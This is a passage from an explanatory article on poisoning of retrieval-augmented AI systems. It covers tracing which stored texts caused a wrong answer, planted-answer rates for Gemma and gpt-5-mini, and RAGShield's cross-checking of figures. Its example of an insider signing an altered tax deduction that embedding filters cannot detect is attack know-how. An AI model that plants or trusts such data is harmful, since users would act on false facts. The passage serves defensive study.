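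The words that best explain the error can differ from the shortest text whose removal stops it, so the system reports them separately. In the Ruiz case, hiding the surname in the court's entry might stop the error, even though the surname is correct and nobody planted it. The reruns also use only the logged passages. If the operator edits the stored text, the next search may return different passages, and Cui and Liu did not test whether the error would come back.

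Some models rarely produce a wrong answer for a tracing system to trace. With poisoned passages from Natural Questions, Google's Gemma gave a planted answer 86 to 95 per cent of the time. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did so only 3 to 6 per cent of the time, because it nearly always declined to answer. Declining avoids a false statement, but an attacker who only wanted to stop the system from answering would still succeed.

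Tran and colleagues list traceback among the field's open problems because it remains "largely diagnostic rather than preventive". They also want tests on a wider range of questions and on stores that change over time. Zhang and colleagues ran a first test of RAGOrigin on a changing store. When they added ten relevant texts per question after the error but before the trace, RAGOrigin still classified at least 98 per cent of texts correctly. A year of updates to a broker's list would be a much bigger change. No one has yet extended RAGOrigin to conversations, where an earlier exchange may have contributed to the error, or to attacks without a particular target.

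### Whether a verified origin protects the store

A better defence might be to keep planted texts out. Publishers can sign documents digitally, and software can then check who issued a document and whether anyone has altered it since. The case for relying on this would be:

1. The store accepts only documents signed by trusted publishers.
2. An outsider can't forge a signature.
3. Nobody can therefore plant a false document.
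4. The figures in the store can therefore be trusted.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) gives a counterexample from American tax guidance. In the example, the standard deduction, an amount of income on which people pay no tax, is $15,000 for a single person. An employee with a valid signing key changes it to $15,500 and signs the new version. The signature is genuine, so the document passes the check, and people who rely on the answer will claim too much. Step 3 fails because insiders can also plant false facts. Step 4 would not follow even if every employee were honest, since a publisher can sign a mistake.

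Many filters would also miss the change because they compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The two versions have a similarity of 0.9997, where 1 means identical. Patil made 174 pairs by altering figures in government-style passages, and neither of the two usual thresholds flagged any of them. Even a change of $50,000 left a similarity of 0.9998.

Patil also offers a proof that every such filter has this blind spot, but the proof assumes that changing a number affects only the part of the embedding that comes from that number. In most current models, the change also alters what the surrounding words contribute, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

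Tracing wouldn't help much either, because it starts with a report, and few taxpayers would notice an extra $500. RAGShield instead compares the figures themselves:

1. Software extracts each amount or percentage from a document.
2. It works out what the figure refers to, such as the standard deduction for a single person.
3. It looks up the same figure in other sources.
4. If none of them agrees, it marks the figure as suspicious. If there is no other source, it marks the figure as unverified.

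Many tax amounts legitimately change every year, so a further check flags figures that change outside the government's usual schedule. Patil generated 430 false figures from real IRS documents. RAGShield caught all of them, while embedding-based filters missed 79 to 90 per cent.

Patil calculates that the method should catch at least 99.5 per cent of altered figures when there are three other sources. The calculation allows for mistakes in extracting figures, but not in the sources themselves. If three websites copied the altered deduction, they would all seem to confirm it, just as a broker who copied the false match would seem to confirm the judgment against Ana Ruiz. And if an insider alters the only document that gives a figure, the software has nothing to compare the figure with.

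Signatures are still useful because they keep out documents from strangers and, after an incident, show whose key signed the altered version. The operator then knows whom to ask and which other documents to check.

### Origin, influence and truth

An investigator who has established one of these things about a stored fact can't infer the other two. Suppose the passages about Australia came from unsigned web pages, and the court and the screening company can each confirm their own records:

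| Stored fact | Verified origin | Influenced the wrong answer | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's record of A. Ruiz of Leeds | yes | yes | yes |
| Match between that record and Ana Ruiz | yes | yes | no |
| Altered tax deduction | yes | yes | no |
| Note that Sydney is the capital | no | yes | no |
| Passage that names Canberra | no | no | yes |

A signature or a reliable history can establish where a stored fact came from. Showing that the fact influenced the answer requires a derivation of the answer or a rerun without the fact, and checking whether the fact is true requires comparing it with a source independent of the store. None of these checks reveals intent, because a clerk who types $15,500 by mistake leaves the same record as an insider who enters it deliberately.
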